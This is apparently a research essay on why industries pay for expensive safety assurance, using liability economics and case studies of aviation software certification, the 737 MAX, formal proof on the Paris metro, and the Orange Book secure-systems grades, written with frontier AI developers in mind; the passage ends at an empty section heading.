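# What makes industries pay for expensive assurance, and whether AI developers face the same pressures

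## What assurance is and what can make a firm pay for it

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is safe or correct, as distinct from the work of making it so. When an engineer redesigns a train's brake to make it safer, the assurance is the work of testing the brake, recording the results and defending them to an inspector. Industries differ widely in how much assurance they pay for. Builders of some train control software, including the Paris metro's, routinely prove mathematically that the critical parts of a program meet their specification. Makers of office software hardly ever do, though faults in ordinary software are expensive. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 estimate of at least $2.41 trillion for the cost of poor software quality in the United States.

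Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to decide how much evidence of safety to buy. The history of older industries shows what has made firms spend money on it and what has failed to.

### From testing to proof

Testing is usually the cheapest form of assurance. Engineers run the system on chosen inputs and look for failures. A third-party audit costs more, because an outside body examines a firm's product or practices and reports how they compare with a stated standard. In certification, an authority or an approved body goes further and attests that the product meets the standard, often as a condition of sale or use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it may draw on tests, audits and proofs. This ranking by cost is rough, since a safety case for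 a large plant can cost far more than a proof about a small program. Any of these counts as heavyweight assurance once it takes a large share of development cost or time.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification. Engineers describe the system and its required behaviour mathematically, then show, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the requirement holds in every possible execution. Testing can reveal faults, but no number of successful tests can prove that none remain, as ter Beek and colleagues explain. This limit matters most where failures must be very rare. Under the European rail standard EN 50128, formal methods are "highly recommended" for software at the top two safety levels, where the tolerable rate of dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion per hour. Ten million hours is more than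 1,100 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by running one train.

Proving code correct has been slow. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Going from 99% correct to 100% is much harder than going from 90% to 99%, and Wayne concludes that full proof wastes money for most of the industry. According to Wayne, even most engineers of medical devices and aircraft don't use it.

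Advocates have struggled to answer with figures. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, gathered data on 54 industrial projects that had used formal techniques. Respondents reported better quality in 92% of the projects, but only 10% gave any view on cost, with 4% reporting a decrease and 6% an increase. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Ter Beek and colleagues report a later survey of 130 specialists, in which 58.5% thought formal methods profitable in the medium and long term and only 15% thought them profitable at once. These results would give a manager under no outside pressure little reason to pay for formal methods.

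### Why a firm buys too little

A firm can be right to decline a proof, because more care is worth buying only while the next dollar spent prevents at least a dollar of expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) models a firm that spends x on care, after which an accident has probability p(x) and does harm h. The best level of care for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm spends too little on care when it leaves part of the harm out of its own calculation.

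Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collected the reasons for such gaps from the economics literature. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for a larger role for insurers, but most of these reasons do not depend on that proposal. A common reason is that buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, so careful makers get the same price as careless ones despite having higher costs. If buyers could tell, they would pay less for a riskier product, and the maker would take proper care without the threat of a lawsuit. Another reason is external harm, which falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The price leaves out this harm even when buyers are fully informed, because the people harmed, such as those living beside a leaking waste plant, are not customers who could buy elsewhere.

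Liability also deters too little when an accident is large, because a firm can lose only what it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it.

Competition can further discourage firms from paying for assurance. Rivals can use a firm's published safety research for free, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to fund it. Where the first firm to market wins customers who stay, months spent on assurance can also cost far more than the engineers' wages. But formal methods can also shorten development. When the chip maker Inmos developed a floating-point unit in the late 1980s, it ran a formal and a conventional development side by side. Woodcock and colleagues report that the formal one finished at least three months sooner, when each month of delay cost an estimated $1 million. Firms may also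 compete on safety, sometimes to excess, where customers can judge it and switch easily between products.

### A worked example

Suppose an assurance programme costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. Expected harm falls by $4.5 billion, from $5 billion to $0.5 billion, so the programme is worth its cost to society.

Now give the firm $20 billion in assets. Its expected damages fall from $0.2 billion to $0.02 billion, a saving of $0.18 billion, so it declines. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, states the general rule. The firm minimises

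x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where y is its assets and q the chance that victims sue. The harm enters only up to the firm's assets, and then only in proportion to the chance of a suit. With a one-in-two chance of suit the saving drops to $0.09 billion. For the programme to pay for itself when a suit is certain, the firm would need about $111 billion to lose. A firm able to pay the whole $500 billion would still decline if the chance of a suit were below about 22%.

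The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. If courts treated the programme as the required care, buying it would remove the firm's expected damages and save $0.2 billion, still far less than the programme's price.

A firm's owners may have more at stake than the assets on its balance sheet, because bankruptcy also costs them future profits, a point Trout takes from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A firm with modest assets and a very high market value might therefore take more care than the example implies. But wanting to survive can also lead a firm to take less care. If it is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than from an accident, it will spend on keeping up instead.

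### Forces that can close the gap

The most direct remedy is prior approval, in which an authority forbids sale or use until it has seen the evidence. *Regulatory Tales* (Landwehr 2021) describes how this works for buildings: officials approve the design, inspect the work as it proceeds, and issue an occupancy permit before anyone moves in. Approval doesn't depend on an accident happening first, but it does need a standard worth enforcing, inspectors able to judge the evidence, and officials willing to refuse. A month after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, scientists and engineers concluded that well-braced wooden buildings, firmly fixed to their foundations, could have withstood it. The city still left earthquake resistance out of its building code, possibly, Landwehr suggests, to avoid scaring off developers. California introduced its first seismic requirement only after an earthquake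 levelled most of downtown Santa Barbara in 1925.

Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm because they may have to pay damages afterwards. It needs a victim who can trace the harm to its source, a court that can judge the case, and a defendant able to pay. Negligence is also a weak incentive for assurance because courts can ask whether a firm followed accepted precautions, but they find it hard to decide how much research it should have done. Shavell lists research and development among the conduct that a negligence standard tends to miss.

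Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular bill. If the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes and set the premium accordingly, the firm has a reason to take more. Otherwise, full cover creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so the law may have to compel it. The amount of cover available is limited too, and Trout puts the most that any company can buy commercially at about $20 billion. In the worked example, adding that much cover to the firm's own assets would raise the programme's value to the firm from $0.18 billion to at most $0.36 billion.

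A buyer can require assurance in the contract only if it would suffer from a failure, knows what evidence to ask for, can check that evidence, and places an order large enough for the supplier to want. Individual consumers seldom meet more than the first of these conditions.

Sometimes a developer pays for assurance because it would itself lose money if its product failed. In the early 1990s a unit of the British bank NatWest developed Mondex, a smartcard that held electronic cash and passed it from card to card with no central check. Anyone who broke the card's security could in effect create money. The unit chose to build to ITSEC E6, one of the highest security grades then available, which required a formal proof that the detailed design kept the security properties of the abstract one. The risk of direct loss can motivate a firm without a regulator or a court, but it protects outsiders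 only when a failure that would hurt them would also hurt the firm.

Reputation has a similar limit. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in firms' market value after environmental violations with the fines and other legal costs. The two were similar in size, so little of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and found the same on newer data. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* examined 73 such events at power and oil companies and also found no significant market response overall.

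Investors punish firms far more severely for deceiving them than for harming neighbours. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that the loss of reputation after false accounting was over 7.5 times the legal penalty. The most likely explanation is that reputation protects the people who trade with a firm, since investors, customers and suppliers can demand better terms or leave, and neighbours cannot. These figures are averages across listed companies, so they do not show what would happen to a firm after a single catastrophe.

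Firms in an industry can also share a reputation, so that one firm's accident drives customers away from its rivals or brings regulation on all of them. Every firm then has a reason to want the others to be careful, but each is also tempted to let the others pay for assurance. A shared reputation is therefore unlikely to change firms' behaviour much unless some body can inspect members and penalise the careless.

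### When liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when firms know their own risks best, can pay for the harm and expect to be sued, and courts need to act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when the harm is too large for the firm's assets, or too scattered or hard to trace for victims to sue.

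In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, at the level of care right for the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm adjusts its care to its own risk, but its incentive is weakened because it may be unable to pay for all the harm or may not be sued. Using both is generally best. The regulator can set a lower minimum than it would without liability, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. But if the incentive from liability is weak enough, no firm does more than the minimum and liability adds nothing. The incentive is probably that weak for the firm in the worked example, which can pay only 4% of the harm.

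Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, see a drawback to using liability and regulation together that Shavell's model leaves out. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an unpredictable verdict discourages useful activity as well as harmful activity. They argue that a firm which meets a safety standard set in advance should in some situations be exempt from all liability. Setting the right standard then matters a great deal. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know each firm's risk but knows how risk varies across the industry and how far care reduces it. With a new technology, the regulator may know neither, and a firm too poor to pay for the harm may then face a rule that requires the wrong precautions.

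### Questions to put to each industry

Any explanation of why an industry bought or declined heavy assurance has to include who bore the loss when a product failed. A firm may have needed no law to make it pay for assurance if the loss fell on the firm itself or on a powerful customer. When the loss fell on strangers, the evidence on environmental violations suggests that bad publicity alone would have done little to make the firm pay.

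It also matters who can check the evidence, because an insurer, buyer or regulator that cannot tell good assurance from a lot of paperwork will reward firms for the paperwork.

Assurance also depends on whether a usable method exists. Engineers can state exactly what a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine, must never do, and researchers have proved a compiler correct on that basis. But Wayne asks how anyone would write a formal specification for telling parks from birds. If nobody can write down what to prove, pressure on a firm can't produce a proof. Methods can also become cheaper. The Mondex team did its proofs by hand to control costs, and later work showed that machine checking had become affordable.

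Finally, a pressure on firms to pay for assurance has force only if someone can withhold something from a firm that refuses. An authority may hold back a permit, a railway its contract, or an insurer its cover. Without such a consequence, the firm is only being urged to pay. The effect of the pressure is to be found in budgets, schedules and cancelled or delayed products, since a firm can publish a safety policy without spending anything on assurance.

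## Airliner software: certification as a condition of sale

An aviation authority must certify a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. It certifies only complete aircraft and engines, including their software, so a manufacturer that can't satisfy the FAA about the software can't sell the aircraft. Carmakers face no such barrier because their software standards are voluntary.

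Most manufacturers show compliance using DO-178C, a standard that industry and regulators wrote together. The first version appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. DO-178C is not law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show compliance. Firms may propose another way, but a firm that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full.

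### From a failure to a software level

Before anyone writes code, engineers list what each aircraft system does and ask what would happen if it stopped, malfunctioned or acted when it shouldn't. They put each failure into one of five severity classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be and the level, from A to E, of any software that could cause it.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
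|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 | Every statement |
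| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required | D | 28 | No rule |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | No rule |

The classes and probabilities come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The objective counts are for the previous version, DO-178B, and come from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). DO-178C raised the top three counts slightly, to 71, 69 and 62.

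An objective is something the firm must show, for example that each requirement can be traced to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. For some objectives, someone independent of the team that did the work must check it, and higher levels have more of these objectives. The total number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives and differ mostly in how much independence and test coverage they require.

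### One failure in a billion hours

The billion-hour figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly a tenth of them on the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one systems accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and divided the limit equally among them. The target of one per billion hours therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

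The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure probability alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is calculated to be, and the FAA gives little weight to a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes numerical failure limits of this kind for AI systems.

As with the rail standard's failure rates, nobody can confirm this one by testing, and DO-178C does not ask anyone to try. Its objectives are all about whether the software is correct, and doing more of them is supposed to make failure rarer. Rushby noticed that the standard never explains why this should work, and suggested an explanation:

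P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Perfect software, in this sense, would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Aviation practice in effect sets the chance that an imperfect program will fail at 1, and relies entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that level A work reduces the chance of imperfection to one in a billion. Several incidents involving software suggest a failure rate nearer one in ten million hours, or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft keeps an imperfect program's chance of failure below one in 1,000, level A may reduce the chance of imperfection no further than about one in 10,000. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the standard owes part of its apparent success to flight and system testing outside it.

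### The coverage rule for level A

Suppose a program should sound a warning if speed or altitude is too low. A tester tries low speed alone, and the warning sounds. When neither is low, it stays silent. These two tests cover both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten to check altitude.

Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes a third test, with low altitude alone. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the rule is a compromise. Trying every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while this rule can need as few as n + 1. For 36 inputs, that means as few as 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years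 at 100 tests a second. Some of the airborne code they examined had decisions with more than 36 conditions.

Engineers must write the tests from the requirements and only then measure which code the tests ran. If they wrote the tests from the code, they could run all of it without learning whether it did the right thing. When the tests miss some code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody asked for.

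### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted figure is that DO-178C adds 25 to 40% to the initial cost of software engineering. It comes from Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a paper published by a consultancy that sells help with the standard. That range is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, which put level D at 15% above the cost of ordinary good-quality software and level C at 35% more effort than level D. Multiplied, these make level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software, before the extra work of levels A and B.

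Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. That ratio isn't comparable with Hilderman's lower one, since ordinary software also needs testing. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers called the cost of the level A coverage rule exorbitant, but the survey recorded opinions and didn't measure the cost.

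Companies rarely publish project records, but one is available for a Brazilian firm's level A flight control software, finished in 2017. The project took 54 months and about 270,000 hours of work, and produced about 170,000 lines of code. Staffing peaked at 55 people during verification, compared with 45 during coding. The planners' general-purpose cost model had predicted 31 months and about 30% fewer hours, partly because they expected a smaller program.

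The Brazilian team produced about 1,150 lines per person-year, and IronFleet, the Microsoft project that proved its code correct, produced about 1,350. The gap means little because the programs are so different and a supplier wrote part of the Brazilian system. Still, the comparison suggests why proof can look affordable to aircraft makers when most of the software industry finds it prohibitively expensive. Aircraft makers compare the cost of proof with the cost of testing that is already very slow.

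### Airbus replaces tests with proof

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its operational teams in 2001. It later used what it calls unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Unit proof replaces unit testing, in which engineers run each small piece of a program on chosen inputs.

An engineer describes in logic what must be true before and after a function runs. If the function limits the angle of a control surface, the condition afterwards might be that the output never exceeds the limit. The engineer then writes the function in the programming language C and gives both the description and the code to a proof tool, which tries to show that the code meets the description for every permitted input. Engineers examine whatever the tool cannot prove. Because the proof covers the source code, they must also show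 that the compiled program keeps the proven properties. Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, because its higher-level requirements are written in ordinary language and some of them depend on hardware.

When Airbus started replacing tests with proofs, the standard, DO-178B, allowed alternative methods, but its rules on verification used the word "test" so often that firms struggled to get credit for a proof. Airbus had to agree the substitution with the certification authorities. DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, now explicitly allows proof to replace testing. Instead of measuring test coverage, a firm that uses proof must show that its requirements specify an output for every input, that data flows only where the design allows, and that all the code has a purpose. It must also justify every assumption behind the proof.

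Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes. They give no figure for Airbus, and employees of Airbus and of companies that sell verification tools helped write the article. The article is more specific about Dassault, which makes business jets and used proof experimentally to check how flight control software handles abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month and brought no gain for a single release, but it saved about a person-month of manual checking on each later release.

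The saving depends on certification, which had already made exhaustive checking compulsory, so proof only had to cost less than the checking it replaced. A firm free to skip that checking would have found proof an added expense. The expense of switching may also explain why proof has spread slowly even in aviation, since a firm with a working test programme must pay to change methods before it saves anything.

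### The 737 MAX and the unsafe specification

DO-178C is good at catching software that fails to meet its specification, but much weaker at catching unsafe specifications. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Moy and Ledinot claimed only that nobody had attributed a death to faulty *implementation* of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The two later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX were not attributed to faulty implementation either.

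Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles, and the company wanted it to fly like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software responded as specified.

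Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The FAA bans single points of failure for catastrophic conditions, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor if it had put the function in that class. More thorough testing of the code would only have confirmed that it met the specification.

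The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' own employees to review some of this certification work on its behalf. Rushby gives the usual defence, that these employees know their systems better than an outsider could and far outnumber the agency's own reviewers. On the MAX, the FAA handed approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing staff. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become.

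Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving over from older 737s.

US authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months, which directly cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Of that, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million went to the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, far less than the grounding and its consequences cost Boeing.

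Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, it must also review the assumptions about how people will respond to a failure. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements the Act's instruction on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to handle a failure should verify that they will notice it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a number on the chance of crew error, so this part of the safety argument still depends on judgement.

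### How much the regulator explains

Certification changes what firms spend. Under DO-178B, software needed this evidence but electronic hardware did not. Hilderman reports that firms moved functions from software into hardware to escape the requirement, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been willing to do the work anyway. Regulators responded with DO-254, a matching standard for hardware.

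The industry's safety record is harder to credit to the regulator. Rushby points out that airliners change slowly, with 10 or 20 years between generations, so there is time to revise a standard in light of experience. A few companies with long histories build most of the systems, and aircraft makers have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Investigators examine every accident and publish what they learn. Some of the software flaws behind recent incidents were so gross that Rushby wondered how they had passed DO-178B, and he worried about work being outsourced to firms with no tradition of safety. Since companies keep their development data private, outsiders can't separate the effect of the standard from that of the culture around it.

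Airlines are expert buyers with a lot to lose in a crash, so they might demand good evidence even without the FAA. Military buyers do something similar, since according to Hilderman most military avionics must now meet DO-178C. But the Southwest discount shows an airline using its bargaining power to keep training cheap. An airline can judge an aircraft's running costs much more easily than it can judge how a hidden function behaves when a sensor fails.

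Crashes are also public, and investigators can usually trace them to a cause, so the manufacturer bears the loss. Boeing's loss was enormous, yet the prospect of it did not make the company recheck its assumption about pilots, probably because Boeing had concluded from its own analysis that such an accident would not happen. A regulator can force a manufacturer to recheck its assumptions before anyone dies, but on the MAX the FAA had left much of that checking to Boeing.

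## Paris metro control and secure operating systems: two buyers who asked for proof

Some customers demand assurance without waiting for a regulator, and two large public buyers have asked for mathematical proof. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, required proof from a supplier in 1995 and was still extending its use two decades later. The US Department of Defense published a security standard in 1983 whose highest level required proof, but then bought very few of the systems that met it.

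### What testing missed on the RER

RATP's first computerised train protection system, SACEM, runs on line A of the RER, the express railway that links Paris with its suburbs. Train protection software applies the brakes if a train goes too fast. Work on SACEM began in 1977 and produced more than 60,000 lines of code. Trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after the developers had finished validating the software, according to Bonvoisin's *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016).

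Software experts, including the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, then described the finished code in mathematical notation and tried to prove it safe without any proof tool. They found dangerous faults that testing had missed. Bonvoisin's slides for the talk *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* mention about 20 unsafe scenarios, though the paper of the same title gives no number. The team corrected the faults before SACEM entered service in 1989, and RATP says it detected no unsafe behaviour in the following 26 years.

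In 1993 RATP paid to turn B, a newer method of Abrial's, into an industrial toolkit named Atelier B. Its partners included the national railway SNCF, the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom and the software company Steria. In 1995 RATP required Matra Transport International to use B for the train protection software on line 14, the first driverless metro line in Paris.

### From specification to code in B

Engineers using B start with what the program must achieve and work towards code, proving each step. Line 14's anti-collision software is an example. The track is divided into blocks, each of which may hold only one train at a time. A trackside computer sends each train a target, a point it must not pass.

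The engineer first writes an abstract specification. It lists the facts the program tracks, such as which blocks are occupied, and states an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. A simplified invariant might be that no train's target lies beyond the next occupied block. The specification describes each operation by its result, for example "choose any target short of the next occupied block", and does not specify how to choose one.

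In the next stage, refinement, the engineer rewrites the specification in more concrete terms, replacing "any target" with a particular calculation and the set of occupied blocks with a table in memory. This may take several rounds.

At every round the tool generates proof obligations, the mathematical statements that must be true for the step to be valid. For an operation S with precondition P and invariant I, the basic obligation is

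I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I

In words, if the invariant and the precondition hold before the operation runs, the invariant still holds afterwards. Further obligations state that the concrete version does only what the abstract version allows. The tool proves most obligations by itself, and engineers guide it through the rest. The last refinement uses only instructions that a translator can convert directly into an ordinary programming language, which was Ada for line 14.

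These proofs don't cover the computer that runs the program, so Matra combined B with the Vital Coded Processor, which detects computing errors by attaching check codes to the data. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), Matra's own account, presents the two together as the basis for the safety level Matra agreed with RATP.

### The effort behind line 14

Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, count about 115,000 lines of B in 1,150 components, which generated 27,800 proof obligations. The developers proved all of them. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report slightly over 110,000 lines of B, translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. RATP's higher figure of 150,000 lines of Ada includes data about the track and trains.

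Engineers had to help prove 8.1% of the obligations, or about 2,250. This took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per engineer per working day. The program for a shuttle line at Roissy airport, finished in 2006, was nearly twice as long, but only 3.3% of its obligations needed help, which took 4.6 person-months. The percentages and times come from Mentré's *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (2014), and he took them from a talk by Abrial.

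Those months are only part of the effort. Mentré also gives figures for New York's Canarsie line, where engineers spent 28 person-months putting the software requirements into formal terms, and nine each on refinement, proof and functional testing. Proof took about a sixth of the total, and formalizing the requirements took half. On line 14, using B also let Matra drop its separate tests of individual pieces of code and of how they fitted together, and keep only the functional tests.

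Lecomte and colleagues, who work for ClearSy, which develops Atelier B, report that nobody found a bug in line 14's software after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in service since October 1998. Bonvoisin similarly says the software has never needed modification since the line opened, but RATP had chosen the method and paid for the tool. No outside party has confirmed the claim.

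RATP's checks during development make the record look less perfect. RATP built 23 models of its own and ran more than 5,000 tests rather than rely on Matra's proofs. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work led to 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the anomalies were in code that Matra had already proved, so their count may be compatible with ClearSy's claim. The 400 criticisms are less surprising, because the proofs took the specifications as given.

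### When RATP could no longer insist on B

RATP required Matra to use B for line 14 six years before the European rail standard EN 50128 appeared in 2001, so the standard cannot explain that decision. EN 50128 gave suppliers a common framework for developing software and recommended formal methods, but it still let them rely on testing alone. French rules introduced in 2002 required an independent assessor to examine new urban rail systems, but the assessor applied standards that also allowed testing alone.

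European procurement law required open competition, and in the early 2000s only two signalling suppliers were using B: Alstom and Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business. RATP could therefore no longer require B in its tenders. Instead, it asked bidders to use B or another method that they could show was equally capable of proving safety.

Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods, which generate and check software from a mathematical model but do not prove it safe. RATP then paid for a second toolkit, Prover Certifier, which could prove properties of software that suppliers had written in their usual way. It gave the toolkit to Ansaldo for line 3 and to Thales for the signalling computers on four other lines. From 2010 RATP also ran proofs in its own safety assessments. Bonvoisin reports that each of these exercises found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed.

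The first proof on a supplier's software costs RATP about as much as a conventional assessment. Checking later versions is much cheaper, and RATP found that replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation workload by roughly 25%. Despite these savings, suppliers that had not already adopted B did not choose full proof once RATP had to accept alternatives, so RATP had to supply the tools or do the work itself.

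The original order had effects well beyond Paris. By 2020 Alstom was reusing its B models in a train control product installed on more than 100 metros. ClearSy's staff concluded from 25 years of selling B that companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires it, or when the methods make a task about ten times faster.

### The Pentagon's grades of security

In the 1960s, time-sharing began to let many people use one computer at once. The US military wanted to store secrets on shared machines even though some users were not cleared to see them, but whenever its "tiger teams" tried to break the controls on existing systems, they succeeded. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of a secure shared system was costing the service $100 million a year (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). The panel recommended building a security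 kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every access to data.

The military at first paid research contractors to build such kernels. In the late 1970s it changed its strategy, deciding to publish criteria and let computer makers build products that met them for general sale. The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. They set out seven classes:

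| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | None |
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry secrecy labels, with rules users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the system's specification fits the model | 5 |
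| A1 | A formal specification, with proof that it fits the model | 4 |

The counts are sums of the yearly figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) and include repeat evaluations of the same product. The usual security model had two central rules. Nobody could read data above their clearance, and no program could copy data to a lower level of secrecy.

Class A1 required proof of the design but not of the code. An early draft included a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the final version omitted it. At the time, a specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended design proofs, arguing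 that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong and that looking for flaws in the design would bring benefits sooner.

### Why Digital Equipment gave up

Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, conceived an A1 security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a design that let several operating systems run on one machine while keeping their data apart, and let customers keep using their existing applications. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. An external field test began in late 1989 and went well. The developers expected an A1 rating, though they had not finished the formal specification.

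Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was "a better business decision than shipping the product". After nine years, the VAX model it ran on was nearing the end of its life. Digital had left support for Ethernet, the standard local network, out of the kernel to save time. Customers were also moving from shared machines to workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

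Export rules reduced the likely market further. Lipner called the State Department's controls on B3 and A1 systems "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. One part of the US government was encouraging companies to build systems that another part made harder to sell. Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough customers anyway.

Honeywell's experience supports Lipner's view of the market. Its SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, but it sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The company aimed for B3 and stopped its formal work.

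Government buyers were part of the problem. One participant recalled tenders that seemed to require strong security, but officials then waived or weakened the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper, newer machines, and low sales pushed up the price of the secure ones.

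The products were also hard to use. In a statement printed in Neumann (2024), *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, Lipner gives the example of a user who wanted to answer a secret message with a less secret one and had to take extra steps to declassify the reply. As personal computers became cheaper, an office could instead give someone a separate machine for each level of secrecy. Lipner thinks impracticality was probably a major reason the products lacked customers. If so, a stricter purchasing rule would have forced agencies to buy systems their staff struggled to use.

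### Enforcing the lower grades

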